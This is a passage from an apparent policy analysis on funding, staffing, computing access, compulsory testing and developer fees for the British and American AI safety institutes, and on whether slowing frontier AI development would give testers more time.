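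AISI is the supporters' best evidence. It has about eight times CAISI's budget and has published far more about dangerous abilities. But money isn't the only reason for the difference, because nobody is reported to have told AISI to stop publishing. A permanent director and permission to publish would cost the American government very little, and a larger budget would do less good without them.

Britain could also afford to spend more on AISI. The minister who praised AISI in June also said the government was investing £1.6 billion in Britain's own AI industry and hardware, almost seven times AISI's four-year budget. That money has other purposes, but a small share of it would make a large difference to AISI.

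Better pay could help fill a few of the hardest jobs to fill. The House bill limits how many "critical technical experts" the American center could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the limit, then withdrew that amendment as well. Paying 50 specialists an extra $150,000 a year would cost $7.5 million annually. That is less than a tenth of AISI's budget but most of CAISI's, so special pay makes sense in the United States only if CAISI's total budget grows.

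The usual objections to special pay are that it is unfair to colleagues who do similar work for less, and that companies can always offer more. AISI's growth suggests that governments only have to pay enough for people who already want the job to accept it, even if companies offer more.

### Who gets to use public computers?

Britain has committed £1 billion to expanding its public AI computing twentyfold. In its budget memorandum, DSIT (2026) reports a £150.3 million increase in 2026–27 for the unit responsible, mainly for public computing and investments in AI companies. That increase alone is two and a half times AISI's average annual budget.

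In the United States, the House committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to put the National AI Research Resource into law. The program began as a pilot in 2024 and gives researchers and students access to computing power, data and software. Obernolte worries that without it, advanced AI research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies".

Public computers have supported useful risk research, such as the study by Maiwald and colleagues. But researchers in every field compete for these machines, so a twentyfold expansion could do little for risk research unless governments reserve some of the capacity for it. More computing power also won't help anyone study a closed model whose developer refuses access.

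### Compulsory access and fees

A legal right of access would speed up testing when a developer causes the delay. Supporters come from very different political camps. Dodds pointed out that even Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, now wants mandatory vetting before release.

If the law required a test for every model, however, the institute could itself cause delays. Suppose each test takes four weeks and an institute can run three at once. It could test 39 models a year, but only if companies spaced out their releases. Anthropic and OpenAI launched four models in the first 22 days of September 2026, so at least one would have had to wait. Governments could avoid most of the queue by taking the right to test any model but testing only the most important ones.

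Fees on developers could pay for the extra staff. A charge equal to 0.01% of the four technology companies' capital spending would raise about $74 million, nearly as much as AISI's annual budget. A government would more likely base the charge on sales. Either way, its testing budget would grow with the industry, and taxpayers would not have to cover the cost.

Companies might pass the fee on to customers, and a flat fee would be hard on small developers. If Britain acted alone, American companies might ask their government to retaliate. An institute funded by fees could also worry that slowing the industry down would reduce its income.

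The US Food and Drug Administration has charged drug companies fees since 1992 to help pay for reviewers, and its reviews have become much faster. The fees came with target dates for decisions, and critics fear that these dates pressure reviewers to approve drugs. A government that charges AI developers should therefore not promise them a result by a fixed date.

### Slowing the industry down

The delay factor depends only on L/d, so halving the time that findings take to come out would help as much as doubling the time that models take to improve. Public institutes can work on publishing faster by themselves, but they need the industry's cooperation or a law to slow the models' improvement.

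Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on governments in September to "pace the frontier", as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days. The exact number is uncertain because it comes from a model of future progress, but a pause by one company does little while its rivals carry on.

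A slowdown across the industry would give testers much more time. It would also delay useful products and medical research, and companies or countries that ignored it could take the lead. Governments would have to check that everyone was complying and find any companies training models in secret, and the methods for doing so are still immature.

Public researchers could work on those methods now. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could develop a research program on verification with the research funder ARIA. Any slowdown would help more if institutes already had the staff and access to use the extra time.
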